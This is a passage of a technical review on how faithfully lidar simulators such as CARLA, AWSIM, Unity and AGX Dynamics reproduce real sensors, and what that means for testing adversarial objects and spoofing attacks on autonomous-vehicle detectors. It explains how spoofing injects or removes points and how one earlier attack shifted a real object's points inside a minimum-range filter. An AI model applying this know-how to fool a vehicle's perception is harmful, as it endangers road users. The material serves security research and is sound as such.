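# Lidar simulation fidelity in tests of adversarial objects and spoofing attacks

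## How a lidar produces a point cloud and how attacks change it

A lidar measures distance by firing short laser pulses, usually infrared, and timing their reflections. On the roof of a self-driving car, it does this in tens of thousands of directions about ten times a second. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that trace the surfaces around the car, usually with an intensity value for each point. A detector, nowadays a neural network, finds vehicles and pedestrians in the cloud, and the car brakes or steers accordingly. Security researchers have been attacking this process since about 2015. Some use real sensors, but software is much cheaper, so much of the work is done by editing recorded point clouds or scanning a virtual street in a driving simulator such as the open-source CARLA.

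Software tests can overstate or understate how well an attack works on a real lidar. Earlier software studies of fake objects assumed that an attacker can place false points exactly in a pattern designed beforehand (chosen-pattern injection). *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on seven lidars and found that it held for only one, the VLP-16, a 16-laser model from 2016 made by Velodyne. On the other six, an attack that needs its exact pattern fails, however well it does on edited scans. The study also found an underestimate in earlier work. A team had guessed the position errors to add to its simulated false points, and the guess was too large, so the computed success rates were generally lower than with errors measured on a real sensor. Whether software overstates or understates an attack's success depends on which part of the measurement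 it leaves out or gets wrong.

### From pulse to point

The sensor gets distance from time of flight. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the relation:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. A reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse leaves comes from a surface 30 m away. Each nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm of distance, so light that reaches the receiver slightly too early or too late produces a point in the wrong place.

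In Sato and colleagues' model of spoofing, a false point can only be moved nearer or farther along the beam. The sensor takes each point's direction from its own record of where it was aiming, and outside light doesn't change that record.

A spinning lidar has lasers set at fixed vertical angles, called channels, and each channel traces one scan line as the sensor turns. The VLP-16 has 16 channels spaced 2° apart, with horizontal steps of 0.1° to 0.4°, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). At 30 m, 2° is a gap of about a metre, so only one or two scan lines hit an ordinary car, and the sensor measures nothing between them. Ouster's *OS1* product page lists 128 channels over 45° for a current sensor, which brings the average gap at 30 m below 20 cm. Simulators do not always reproduce the real channel spacing.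 CARLA, for example, spaces its channels evenly, whereas real sensors pack them more densely near the horizon, according to *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026).

A real beam also has width, which grows with distance (beam divergence). Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* gives a spot 12.7 mm wide and 9.5 mm tall at the lens, widening by 3.0 milliradians horizontally and 1.5 vertically. A milliradian is a millimetre per metre, so at 30 m the pulse lights a patch roughly 10 cm wide and 5 cm tall. When the patch straddles the edge of an object, some of the light continues to whatever is behind it. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) fitted a noise model to the lidar of a walking robot and identified beam divergence as the dominant distortion. It produced false points at depth jumps, which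 the model reproduces by mixing the near distance with the background distance. The same mechanism applies to lidars on cars, but the size of the effect will differ because that sensor's beam is several times wider than the VLP-32C's.

### How much light comes back

Whether a pulse yields a point at all depends on the power that returns. For a matt surface that fills the beam, Guo's derivation comes to:

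received power = P × ρ × cos θ × T² × η × A / (π × R²)

P is the peak power of the outgoing pulse, and ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, the share of light it sends back. θ is the angle of incidence, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. When the beam hits head-on, cos θ is 1, and a tilt of 60° halves the return. T is the share of light that survives a one-way trip through the air, and it is squared because the light travels out and back. η is the efficiency of the receiving optics, and A is the area of the opening that collects the light. R is the distance, and doubling it leaves a quarter of the power. The π comes from the way a matt surface scatters light over a whole hemisphere.

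The square of the distance appears only once in the formula because the whole pulse hits the surface and only the scattered light spreads out on its way back. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) restricts the formula to objects wider than the beam is at their distance. The share of the pulse that hits a smaller object also shrinks with distance, so the return fades faster than the formula predicts.

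The receiver then compares the signal with a threshold set above the noise, which in daylight includes scattered sunlight. In Guo's model, the threshold is five times the typical noise fluctuation, and the maximum range is the distance at which a reflection exceeds the threshold half the time. Near that distance, the same surface can return a point on one pulse and none on the next, which is called ray drop. The range depends strongly on the surface's reflectivity. Ouster lists a range of 90 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the light, compared with a maximum range of 200 m.

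### Several returns, and what the sensor discards

Because the beam has width, one pulse can produce several returns. The VLP-32C can report the strongest return, the last, or both, but it reports both only when the two surfaces are at least a metre apart. Velodyne also describes a case where a small part of the beam hits a retroreflector, such as a road sign, and sends back more energy than the rest of the beam. An infinitely thin ray cannot reproduce this case.

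*Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) examines how repeated measurements in the same direction vary, using recordings from two stationary or nearly stationary lidars. Readings of a flat wall had a standard deviation of 2 cm. In a direction that passed through a window, three of thirty readings apparently came from the glass, about 11 m away, and the others from inside the room. Readings through one tree differed by as much as 2 m, and some pulses in the parking-lot recording produced no return. Plain ray casting, which computes where a line first meets a surface, gives the same range every time. An attack that works on one such scan has therefore been tested on only one of the point clouds that a real sensor might have produced.

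The receiver records a waveform, the strength of the incoming light over time. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) that a processor picks out a peak and the sensor normally discards the rest to save storage and bandwidth. This peak selection is the core of sensor filtering, the processing inside the lidar that determines which returns become points. *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (2026) models sensor filtering with a handful of settings, including a noise threshold, a cap on strong signals and the pulse width. The pulse width limits how close two surfaces can be before their reflections merge. With a 5-nanosecond pulse, that distance is about 75 cm.

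Filtering can remove real objects along with noise. Sensors that keep only the few strongest peaks per direction can lose a real object when stronger ghost reflections lie along the same ray, according to *Towards Real-Time Full-Waveform LiDAR Transformers via Intensity-Guided Token Reduction and Physics-Aware Augmentation* (2026). Many sensors also discard everything closer than some minimum distance. Ouster's *Minimum Range Threshold* documentation lists settings of 0, 30 or 50 cm, with 50 as the default on current models. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier attack that exploited such a filter by shifting a real object's points to within the minimum distance, so that the lidar deleted them. Newer sensors may also vary their firing times at random (timing randomization) or mark their own pulses with a recognizable pattern (pulse fingerprinting). Outsiders mostly have to infer all this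 from a sensor's behaviour because commercial processing is usually proprietary, as *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) notes.

### From points to boxes

The sensor outputs a point cloud as a list of coordinates and intensities. Cao and colleagues describe how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, detected obstacles in it in 2019. Apollo first dropped points outside the road area and sorted those within 60 m into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above. It computed eight numbers for each cell, such as the height of the highest point, the mean intensity and the number of points. A neural network used these to estimate the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. Apollo kept cells with a probability above 0.5, joined them into clusters, dropped clusters with a low average confidence score and drew a box around each of the rest. A tracker then linked the boxes from scan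 to scan. Other detectors divide space into small 3D cells or work on the points directly, but they also output boxes and scores.

A detector discards any predicted box whose score falls below its confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer real cars but report more that don't exist, so the choice of threshold affects how vulnerable the detector appears to attacks that hide objects and to attacks that create fake ones.

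Researchers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a detector puts a correctly sized box 90 cm too far forward on a car 4.5 m long, the two boxes share 80% of one box's volume and together cover 120% of it, so the IoU is 0.67.

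Studies differ on whether that counts as finding the car. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) require an IoU of at least 0.7 in *ATLAS*, a benchmark of attacks on lidar detectors, while Sato and colleagues accept any IoU above zero. If the car is fake, the misplaced box is a successful attack under Sato's rule and a failed one under the ATLAS rule. If the car is real and the attacker wants to hide it, the attack fails under Sato's rule but succeeds under the ATLAS rule, even though the detector still reports a vehicle less than a metre from the car's true position. A stricter overlap requirement therefore lowers the measured success rate of attacks that add fake objects and raises that of attacks that hide real ones. Attack success rates from the two studies are not comparable without allowing for this difference.

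### Adversarial objects and spoofing

An adversarial object is a physical shape optimized to make a detector miss or mislabel something. The lidar works normally and measures a real surface, and the error occurs when the detector interprets the points. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), the approach is limited because the attacker has to place the object in the scene, the object affects only a small area, and the attack depends on the particular detector. The attack also depends on the lidar capturing the shape accurately enough, which is affected by scan lines and beam divergence.

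Spoofing sends false signals to the lidar so that it reports wrong points, without changing the physical scene. Injection attacks aim to make a false object appear, and removal attacks aim to make a real one disappear. An attacker can remove a car without erasing its points, because scattering them to random distances can destroy the shape that the detector needs. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, also covers reflective objects such as mirrors. These need no optimized shape or laser, because they mislead the sensor by redirecting its own light.

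Adding false points to a point cloud does not necessarily make perception software detect a false object. Cao and colleagues reproduced an existing spoofing method on a real VLP-16 and passed the results to Apollo, which detected no obstacle in any of the several patterns they tried, including a wall. The average success rate reached about 75% only after they optimized the positions of the points in software.

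### Three levels of test

A digital test edits recorded scans in software. In ATLAS, a recent and fairly careful example, Zhang and colleagues edited 195 recorded drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They either inserted vehicles assembled from the lidar points of real ones or deleted points in a sector around a real car. They made false points hide whatever lay behind them, and they took the share of deleted points from earlier measurements on a real sensor. The background in such a test has passed through every step of a real lidar, but the edits skip those steps, so their realism depends on what the researchers built in.

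In a simulator test, a virtual lidar scans a virtual scene. This tests the geometry of the scan: which directions the sensor samples, what blocks what, and how many points land on an object. Rott, Ritter and colleagues (2024) state that *LiMOX*, their ray-tracing lidar model with measured infrared reflectivities, leaves out the emitter, the receiver and the signal processing. Other models are more elaborate, such as the waveform simulation in *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration*, which runs on CARLA scenes and includes peak detection.

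| Step | Digital test: the edited points | Simulator test: plain ray casting |
|---|---|---|
| Time of flight | Researchers choose the distance | Software computes it from the geometry |
| Scan directions | Realistic if the points stay on the sensor's grid | Included, with idealized spacing in CARLA |
| Beam divergence | Only as far as copied points carry it | Absent |
| Strength of the return | Copied or assigned | Simplified |
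| Several returns per pulse | Set by a rule, if at all | Absent |
| Sensor filtering | Set by a rule, if at all | Absent |
| Detector | Runs in full | Runs in full |

In a physical test, a real lidar scans a real object or receives a real spoofing signal, so the test includes every step up to the point cloud. It covers only one sensor model, one set of settings and the distances the researchers tried, and it includes the detector only if they also run one. Many studies combine physical and digital testing. Cao and colleagues spoofed a real lidar, but their 75% success rate came from software that modelled what they had measured on the sensor, so it belongs with the digital results.

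## What CARLA and other simulators compute when they scan a scene

CARLA's lidar does little more than compute where straight lines from the virtual sensor first meet a surface. Two source files contain nearly the whole procedure. CARLA's *RayCastSemanticLidar.cpp* (2026) sets the directions of the rays and finds the surfaces they hit. This code is part of the semantic lidar, which labels each point with the object it lies on, but the ordinary lidar uses it too. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp* (2026) then computes intensity, removes some points and adds noise.

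### From ray to point in CARLA

CARLA's code spaces the lidar channels evenly between the top and bottom of the field of view. The defaults in *LidarDescription.h* (2026) are 32 channels between 10° above the horizon and 30° below it, which puts neighbouring scan lines 1.29° apart. The sensor turns ten times per second and casts 56,000 rays in that time, so each channel gets 175 rays per turn, one every 2.06°. At 50 m, the rays are 1.1 m apart vertically and 1.8 m apart horizontally, so one or two would hit the rear of a car. But the default range is 10 m, so the sensor would not detect a car at that distance. Researchers have to change these settings for almost any road test, and a result from CARLA is hard to interpret without knowing which settings they used.

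For each direction, CARLA draws a line from the sensor to its maximum range, and Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA runs on, returns the first surface on that line. The search uses each object's detailed mesh because a simplified collision box would erase the bumps and hollows that adversarial shapes depend on. It returns only one hit, and CARLA's code switches off the option to return the surface's material as well. A window therefore either blocks the line completely or has no effect on it, depending on how the scene's designers built it. CARLA cannot reproduce the mix of readings that Rife and Li recorded from window glass and the room behind it.

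All the rays in a simulation step start from the same sensor position, and nothing in the scene moves until the next step. CARLA's *Sensors reference* calls the result a "static picture". A real lidar keeps turning while traffic moves. At ten turns per second, a car driving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during one scan. Running the simulation at 100 steps per second instead of 10 would break this movement into jumps of 20 cm, but it would require computing ten times as many steps.

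CARLA then calculates the intensity of each point:

intensity = exp(−a × d)

Here d is the distance in metres and a is the attenuation rate, 0.004 per metre by default. At that rate, the intensity is 0.82 at 50 m and 0.67 at 100 m. Intensity depends only on these two values, so a black surface and a white one at the same distance get the same intensity, whatever their angle to the sensor. The semantic lidar reports the angle of incidence with each point, but the ordinary lidar doesn't use it.

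CARLA's formula includes only one factor from Guo's formula for received power, the loss in the air. Under Guo's formula, a matt surface that reflects 80% of the light returns eight times as much power as one that reflects 10%. Moving either surface from 50 m to 100 m cuts the power by 75%, even in perfectly clear air, whereas CARLA's intensity falls by 18%.

Many real sensors correct the raw power for distance and report an estimate of the surface's reflectivity, which ideally varies with the material but not with distance. CARLA's intensity varies only with distance, so a detector that has learned from real scans to use intensity, as Apollo's did, gets no information from it beyond the distance it already has.

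### Missing points and noise

CARLA imitates ray drop with two random steps. Before it traces any rays, it discards each one with a probability of 0.45, the general drop-off rate. After tracing, it keeps every point with an intensity above 0.8, the intensity limit. A point at or below the limit survives with this probability:

chance of keeping the point = 0.6 + 0.5 × intensity

The 0.6 is one minus the drop-off at zero intensity, which is 0.4 by default. The 0.5 is that 0.4 divided by the intensity limit of 0.8, so the chance of keeping a point reaches 1 at the limit. A comment in CARLA's *RayCastLidar.h* (2026) gives a steeper slope of 0.75. That looks like a mistake, because the chance would then pass 1 at an intensity of 0.53 and no point closer than about 157 m would drop out at this step, whereas the *Sensors reference* describes a drop-off that shrinks to zero only at the limit.

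With the default attenuation, intensity falls to 0.8 at 56 m. The intensity-based step therefore does nothing at the default range of 10 m, and not much at longer ones:

| Distance | CARLA intensity | Points lost to intensity-based drop-off | Rays that yield a point after both steps | Received power relative to 50 m, clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.96 | 0% | 55% | 25 |
| 50 m | 0.82 | 0% | 55% | 1 |
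| 100 m | 0.67 | 6.5% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 200 m | 0.45 | 17.5% | 45% | 0.06 |

*The power column follows the inverse-square part of Guo's formula. The fourth column counts only rays that would meet a surface.*

CARLA's lost points differ from a real sensor's in pattern as well as number. A real lidar loses points where too little light returns, mostly on dark, shiny or steeply tilted surfaces. CARLA drops each ray's point independently at random, with the same probability for every surface at a given distance, so a black car at 100 m loses the same share of its points, on average, as a white van beside it. The Ouster sensor's range for such dark surfaces is less than 100 m, so it might miss most of the black car.

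In the last step, CARLA can add range noise by shifting each point along its ray by a random amount from a normal distribution, but the default standard deviation is zero. When turned on, the noise affects all surfaces alike and never changes a ray's direction. The random number generator starts from a fixed seed, so a researcher who repeats an identical run may get the same missing rays instead of a new random sample.

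### What recent releases changed

CARLA's lidar last had a major overhaul in September 2020, when *release 0.9.10* (2020) made it faster and added a semantic variant. The headlines for later releases cover maps, vehicles, traffic and a move to a newer version of Unreal Engine, but not lidar physics. Version 0.9.16 (CARLA, 2025) added left-hand traffic, a direct connection to the robotics framework ROS 2 and a link to NVIDIA's style-transfer model, Cosmos Transfer1. The 2026 source code still computes lidar intensity from distance and attenuation alone.

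The documentation does list a newer sensor, a hybrid solid-state lidar that sweeps its beams across a forward-facing sector. Its default settings come from the AT128, made by the Chinese company Hesai, so it can be compared with Hesai's *AT128P 128-Channel Hybrid Solid-State Lidar User Manual* (2026), which covers a member of the same family. Both sensors have 128 channels from 12.5° below the horizon to 12.9° above it, a horizontal field of view of 120° and horizontal steps of 0.1° at ten scans per second. CARLA spaces the channels evenly at 0.2°, which matches the manual's vertical resolution beyond 7.2 m.

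The real AT128P scans more coarsely at distances under 7.2 m, with vertical steps of 0.8° and horizontal steps of 0.2°. CARLA keeps the fine grid at every distance, so it aims eight times as many rays as the real sensor at an object 5 m away, and more than four times as many remain after the general drop-off. The real sensor can report the first, last or strongest return, or certain pairs of them, and its range readings have a standard deviation of 3 cm. CARLA's version reports a single return and adds no noise by default. It has the same intensity rules, drop-off rules and default range of 10 m as the older lidar, whereas the real sensor detects a surface of 10% reflectivity at up to 210 m.

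### One beam at 50 metres

Velodyne's *Envelope VLP-16* (2014), a technical drawing, gives the VLP-16 about the same beam divergence as the VLP-32C. At 50 m, the beam is 15 cm wider and 7.5 cm taller than at the lens, while CARLA's ray has no width at any distance.

Such patches fill far more of the scene horizontally than vertically. According to Velodyne's data sheet for the same lidar, *Puck Real-Time 3D LiDAR Sensor* (2018), measurements along a scan line are 0.2° apart at ten turns per second. That is 17 cm at 50 m, so the patches along a line nearly touch. The scan lines are 1.75 m apart at that distance, and the patches cover only about 4% of the height between one line and the next.

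If an upright pole 3 cm wide stands 50 m away, the real beams are close enough together that at least one in each scan line lights part of it. The pole intercepts at most about a fifth of a beam, and whether that produces a point depends on the pole's reflectivity and on the receiver. Simulated rays have no width, so with the same beam spacing, the chance that a ray in a given scan line hits the pole is only about one in six. Because CARLA fires all its channels at the same horizontal angles, the pole appears either in every scan line that crosses it or in none, before random drop-off.

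At the edge of a larger object, CARLA and a real lidar can place a point on different surfaces. For example, the side of a car might be 50 m away, with a wall 10 m behind it and the centre of the beam passing just beside the car. CARLA follows the centre line and reports the wall at 60 m. With a real beam, perhaps 30% of the light hits the car and 70% continues to the wall. The strength of each return is proportional to its share of the light, multiplied by the reflectivity of the surface and divided by the square of the distance. If the car reflects 60% of the light and the wall 10%, the car's return is 3.7 times as strong as the wall's. A lidar set to report the strongest return then puts the point on the car. In last-return mode it reports the wall, and in dual mode it can report both.

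With the reflectivities swapped, the wall's return is almost ten times as strong as the car's, and the strongest-return setting gives the same result as CARLA. So the apparent width of a real car depends slightly on its paint, what is behind it and a sensor setting, none of which affects the width in CARLA.

If the wall were only 30 cm behind the car, the two reflections could merge into a single false point between the surfaces. Hesai lists a filter for "interstitial points" on some of its models, presumably to remove points like this. Users choose which filters to apply, so two identical sensors can record the same edge differently.

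### Simulators that model more

AWSIM is a simulator for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its developer, TIER IV, supplies presets for ten real lidars, with laser angles taken from the manufacturers' manuals, so the simulated scan lines need not be evenly spaced. By default, AWSIM adds noise to both distance and angle, with standard deviations of 2 cm and 0.057°. At 50 m, one standard deviation of angular noise shifts a point sideways by about 5 cm. Users can also give objects an intensity texture, an image that sets how strongly each part of the surface reflects.

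AWSIM can simulate beam divergence too, but this is off by default because it needs much more computing power. The dual-return modes depend on divergence, so a user who selects dual return and leaves divergence off gets the same point twice for every ray. The scan looks richer but contains no extra information. Distortion from the sensor's own motion is also off by default. A test run in AWSIM may therefore use a scan that models hardly more of the optics than one from CARLA.

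Unity, which makes the game engine that AWSIM runs on, sold its own sensor simulator until discontinuing it in December 2023, according to Unity's *advanced lidar features*. Unity's *What is a LiDAR?* describes three lidar models. The first uses ray tracing and has settings for beam divergence, samples per beam and laser wavelength, as well as material properties that depend on wavelength. The second samples a depth image and sets intensity to a constant. The third casts rays against the simplified shapes that the physics engine uses for collisions, so it would scan an adversarial object as a plain box if that were the object's collision shape.

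Even Unity's most detailed model ignores the animation of jointed figures and scans each in its original pose, so a walking pedestrian keeps the same pose in the point cloud unless the user builds the body from separate parts. When a beam hits an edge like the one at 50 m, the model can either pick one of the beam's samples at random or average them. If the average includes distance, the model places a point in mid-air between the surfaces, even when they are 10 m apart and a real receiver would detect two clear peaks. According to Unity's *Beam Divergence*, setting another Unity tool to one sample per beam turns off both divergence and the loss of power with distance.

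AGX Dynamics, a commercial physics engine from the Swedish company Algoryx, traces lidar rays past the first surface they hit. According to Algoryx's *AGX sensor tech report*, each ray splits at a surface into a reflected part and a transmitted part, whose strengths depend on the material. The transmitted part can pass through a window and reach the room behind it, and the reflected part can bounce off a shiny surface onto another object, which causes multipath. The simulator also computes returns from the air. The default beam divergence in Algoryx's *agxSensor::LidarProperties* is 1 milliradian, less than the VLP-16's, so matching a particular sensor requires changing the settings.

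| Effect | CARLA | AWSIM | Unity, ray-traced model | AGX Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam divergence | No | Optional, off by default | Yes, adjustable | Yes, adjustable |
| Multiple returns | No | Optional, needs divergence | Samples picked or averaged | Computed at each surface |
| Material reflectivity | No | Set by the user for each object | Yes, by wavelength | Yes |
| Incidence angle | Semantic lidar reports it; no effect on intensity | – | – | Surface geometry stored at each hit |
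| Multipath | No | No step for it in the pipeline | – | Yes, through reflected rays |
| Motion during the scan | Only between simulation steps | Optional, off by default | Yes, by interpolating the sensor's position | – |
| Sensor filtering | Random drop-off only | Choice of return and range limits | Range limits | – |

*The table leaves combinations marked with a dash open.*

Several other simulators treat intensity even more simply than CARLA, or did until recently. Project AirSim produces an ideal lidar scan with no simulated return intensity, according to IAMAI Simulations' *Lidar sensor*. In the physics simulator Project Chrono, users could not properly set how strongly a material reflects lidar light until August 2024, when a developer added the function in reply to a question (Yan and Batagoda, 2024, *Modelling the intensity returns of lidar sensor*).

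A more detailed model can also introduce its own errors. NVIDIA's RTX lidar can simulate either idealized rays or beams with a realistic, bell-shaped profile. In *Getting range bias when using GAUSSIAN_BEAM as ray-type for RTX LiDAR*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user placed a wall 2 m from the virtual sensor. The sensor measured the distance as 2.0 m with idealized rays and 2.205 m with the realistic beam. This is one user's report and the post does not identify the cause, but a 20 cm error is several times the range noise of the AT128P.

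Proprietary sensor filtering is the hardest part to add. In *Real-Time LiDAR Sensor Modeling*, a thesis project with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, Zhou and Garau Chen (2026) improved CARLA's intensity calculation for a virtual copy of a Swedish test track by adding distance, incidence angle and material reflectivity. But their real Ouster sensor applied proprietary processing to its measurements before outputting a reflectivity value, and they concluded that a direct analytical model was not feasible. They instead fitted a curve that converts the simulated intensities so that their overall distribution resembles the real one. Such a curve cannot predict which returns the firmware discards.

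### Predictions for adversarial shapes

CARLA leaves out material reflectivity, but this probably isn't a serious problem for an adversarial object with a matt surface at short range. Ouster gives a range of 90 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. At 10 m, the sensor would receive 81 times as much power from the same surface as at 90 m, and still 14 times as much if the surface were tilted by 80°. Nearly every ray that hits such an object should therefore produce a point, whatever the object's colour. CARLA should reproduce the shape, but the intensities will be wrong, which matters for detectors that use them. Shiny surfaces are an exception because they reflect most of the light in one direction, usually away from the sensor.

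CARLA's default drop-off causes the opposite error at this range by deleting 45% of the rays. A shape optimized under these settings therefore has roughly half the points that a real sensor with the same ray pattern would record. The additional points from a real sensor could make the object either easier or harder to detect. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the general drop-off to zero.

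Beam divergence should matter more for finer shapes and at longer distances. The VLP-16's beam widens by 3 cm over 10 m, so a 3 cm bump at that distance may blur into its surroundings, as may a 15 cm detail at 50 m. An attack that depends on small ridges or sharp edges should therefore be weaker with a physical object than in simulation, and should lose strength faster with distance than the simulation predicts. Attacks that depend on overall size and outline should survive better. Real channel angles could also spoil an attack tuned to CARLA's even spacing, since the scan lines would cross the object at different heights.

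Motion during the scan probably distorts an object's shape very little. On each turn, the beam takes about 1.4 milliseconds to cross an object that takes up 5° of the sensor's view. Even at a relative speed of 30 m/s, the object moves only 4 cm in that time. It may still appear metres from where it would in a static scan.

### Predictions for spoofed signals

Spoofing signals act on a lidar's receiver, which a ray caster does not simulate. The ray caster calculates distance directly from the scene's geometry, without emitting a pulse, timing its return or comparing a signal with a threshold. Adding beam divergence or better material models does not change this.

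Researchers who want to study spoofing in a simulator have to edit the finished scan, as in a digital test. AWSIM can blank out chosen ranges of angles, either permanently or at intervals. This function is meant to imitate sensor faults, but its effect is close to that of a removal attack. Researchers can use it to test how a driving system handles a missing sector of the point cloud, but they have to assume that the attack on the sensor worked.

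The success rate in such a test therefore applies only when the attacker controls the points, and it should exceed the rate on a real sensor when that control is incomplete. Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting should widen the gap, because they can scatter or suppress false points on a real lidar but don't affect a simulated attack unless the researcher models them. Sato and colleagues' results for chosen-pattern injection are early evidence for this prediction.

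The choice of return should also matter. When a false signal and a real reflection arrive from the same direction, a sensor that reports only the strongest return keeps the stronger of the two, while a dual-return sensor may report both. The real background could then show through an injected car, and a car that an attacker meant to remove could keep some of its points. A scan edited by replacing one point with another would not reproduce this.

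## Comparisons of simulated and real scans of the same scene

A simulated scan and a real one are hard to compare unless both show the same scene. If they show different streets, differences in a detector's output may come from the lidar model or from the streets themselves. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) compares simulated scans of 3D models of real city locations with real scans of the same places. Reproducing the traffic as well takes more work, but it lets researchers compare the scans car by car.

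### Twenty highway scenes, copied and rescanned

In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) built digital copies of twenty 20-second stretches of driving on a Californian highway and scanned them with virtual versions of the car's three lidars. Reconstruction methods have improved since, but the study tests the missing effects one at a time. Its basic simulator uses plain ray casting, as CARLA does, and every ray that hits something yields a point. Unlike CARLA, it uses the real sensors' laser angles and moves both the car and the surrounding traffic during each scan.

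The researchers copied each missing effect from the real scan of the same moment instead of modeling it, which shows how much a perfect model of that effect would help. For ray drop, they deleted every simulated point in a direction where the real scan had none. For secondary returns, they added the real points that came from further echoes of a pulse. They also added other real points that the simulation had missed, which they attributed to causes such as multipath, beam divergence, very reflective surfaces and exhaust or fog. Where both scans had a point in the same direction, they could replace the simulated distance with the real one. All four edits together reproduce the real scan.

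The same driving software then processed the real and simulated scans. Average precision (AP) scores the detector from 0 to 1 and falls when it misses labelled vehicles or reports false ones. The AP gap is the difference in AP between real and simulated scans. Detection agreement uses the detections on the real scan, instead of the labels, as the correct answers and scores the detections on the simulated scan against them. A score of 1 means the detector produced the same boxes on both scans, including any mistakes. Boxes needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as a match. Plan discrepancy measures how far apart the two planned paths are five seconds ahead. An illustration gives it in metres, but the formula sums squared distances, so the values are best compared only with each other.

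| Simulated scan | AP gap | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and traffic frozen during the scan | 0.20 | 0.49 | 4.57 |
| Basic simulator | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| + ray drop | 0.035 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| + secondary returns | 0.044 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| + other missing points | 0.046 | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| + secondary returns and other missing points | 0.056 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| + corrected distances | 0.052 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
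| + corrected distances and ray drop | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| + everything except ray drop | 0.053 | 0.91 | 1.69 |

*A perfect simulator would score 0 for the AP gap and plan discrepancy, and 1 for agreement.*

Freezing the scene during each scan lowered agreement the most. Vehicles at highway speed move about 3 m during a scan, and a shift of about 80 cm is enough to take a car's box below the required overlap. The detector probably still found many of these cars, but in the wrong place. Almost all of the loss came from freezing the other vehicles. Freezing only the sensor's own motion left agreement at 0.77, perhaps because the driving software already corrects for that motion. Spacing the laser channels evenly lowered agreement from 0.77 to 0.73. CARLA both freezes the scene during a scan and spaces the channels evenly.

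Correcting only the distance errors below 2 m raised agreement to 0.80, and correcting only those above 10 m raised it to 0.83. An error that large can arise when a real pulse passes through a window that is opaque in the simulated copy. Replacing the reconstructed vehicles with purchased 3D models of the same type and similar size lowered agreement to 0.68. In one scene, the purchased model was larger than the real car and hid the car behind it.

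Adding ray drop alone made agreement slightly worse, but adding it to corrected distances gave the best result in the table. The point counts suggest a reason. *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) reports that 21% and 25% of the simulated points from the two side lidars have no real counterpart, while 15% of the real points are missing from the simulation. By these figures, the basic simulated scans have about 8% and 13% more points than the real ones. Deleting the unmatched points without adding the missing ones leaves the simulated scans with 15% fewer points than the real ones.

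Secondary returns made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them cut the plan discrepancy by 16%. Some of them caused false detections on the real scan, and the edited simulation reproduced those detections.

Most of the disagreement was at long range. The basic simulator's agreement was 0.95 within 40 m, 0.83 from 40 to 80 m, 0.60 from 80 to 150 m and 0.35 beyond that. Filling in the missing points raised the last figure to 0.58. This fits the expectation that beam divergence matters more with distance, although multipath and other causes contribute to the same group of points. Plain ray casting with accurate geometry and motion therefore gives nearly the same detections as a real lidar for ordinary cars at close range.

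The pattern held for a detector retrained with noisy points and for driving software that predicts occupied space instead of bounding boxes. But all the scenes come from one highway in ordinary weather, and none of the systems used the intensity of the lidar returns.

### Learned ray drop and intensity

Guillard, Vemprala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs*, trained a neural network to predict ray drop and intensity from camera images. The training data came from cars that recorded the same streets with both a camera and a lidar. The network learns, for example, that windows rarely return a pulse and that number plates return a strong one. Its training objective favours the typical outcome for each surface, so it does not reproduce points that go missing at random. To correct a CARLA scan, the researchers render a camera image of the virtual scene, run the network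 on it, delete the points it marks as dropped and assign intensities to the rest. They then remove a random 45% of the points, which is CARLA's default.

They measured the gain by training a second network on CARLA scans alone and testing how well it marked vehicles in real ones. The score is again an IoU, here between the marked and true vehicle areas. On Waymo data it was 45.7% with unedited scans, 53.1% with random removal only and 59.4% with the learned correction. On SemanticKITTI, a German dataset recorded with a different lidar, the three scores were 25.9%, 27.5% and 31.3%. Training on real Waymo scans gave 84.8%, so the learned correction closed about a third of the gap between unedited CARLA data and real data. The corrected scans reached 62.6% when random removal was set to 10% instead of CARLA's default 45%.

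These scores measure how useful the scans are for training, not how closely they match a real scan of the same scene. A correction could help a network learn what cars look like in general and still delete the wrong points on a particular car.

*DRUM* (2026) learns ray drop with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model reproduces the missing points around car windows. Adding this ray drop to the training data more than doubled the segmentation score of networks that process a scan as an image, compared with training on the uncorrected rendering.

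Both methods depend on the surfaces in their training recordings. Windows and number plates appear thousands of times in those recordings, but an adversarial object probably has no close counterpart. Guillard and colleagues' network would have to use the object's visible colour to predict how it reflects infrared light, and paints that look alike can reflect infrared light differently.

### Intensity on a Swedish test track

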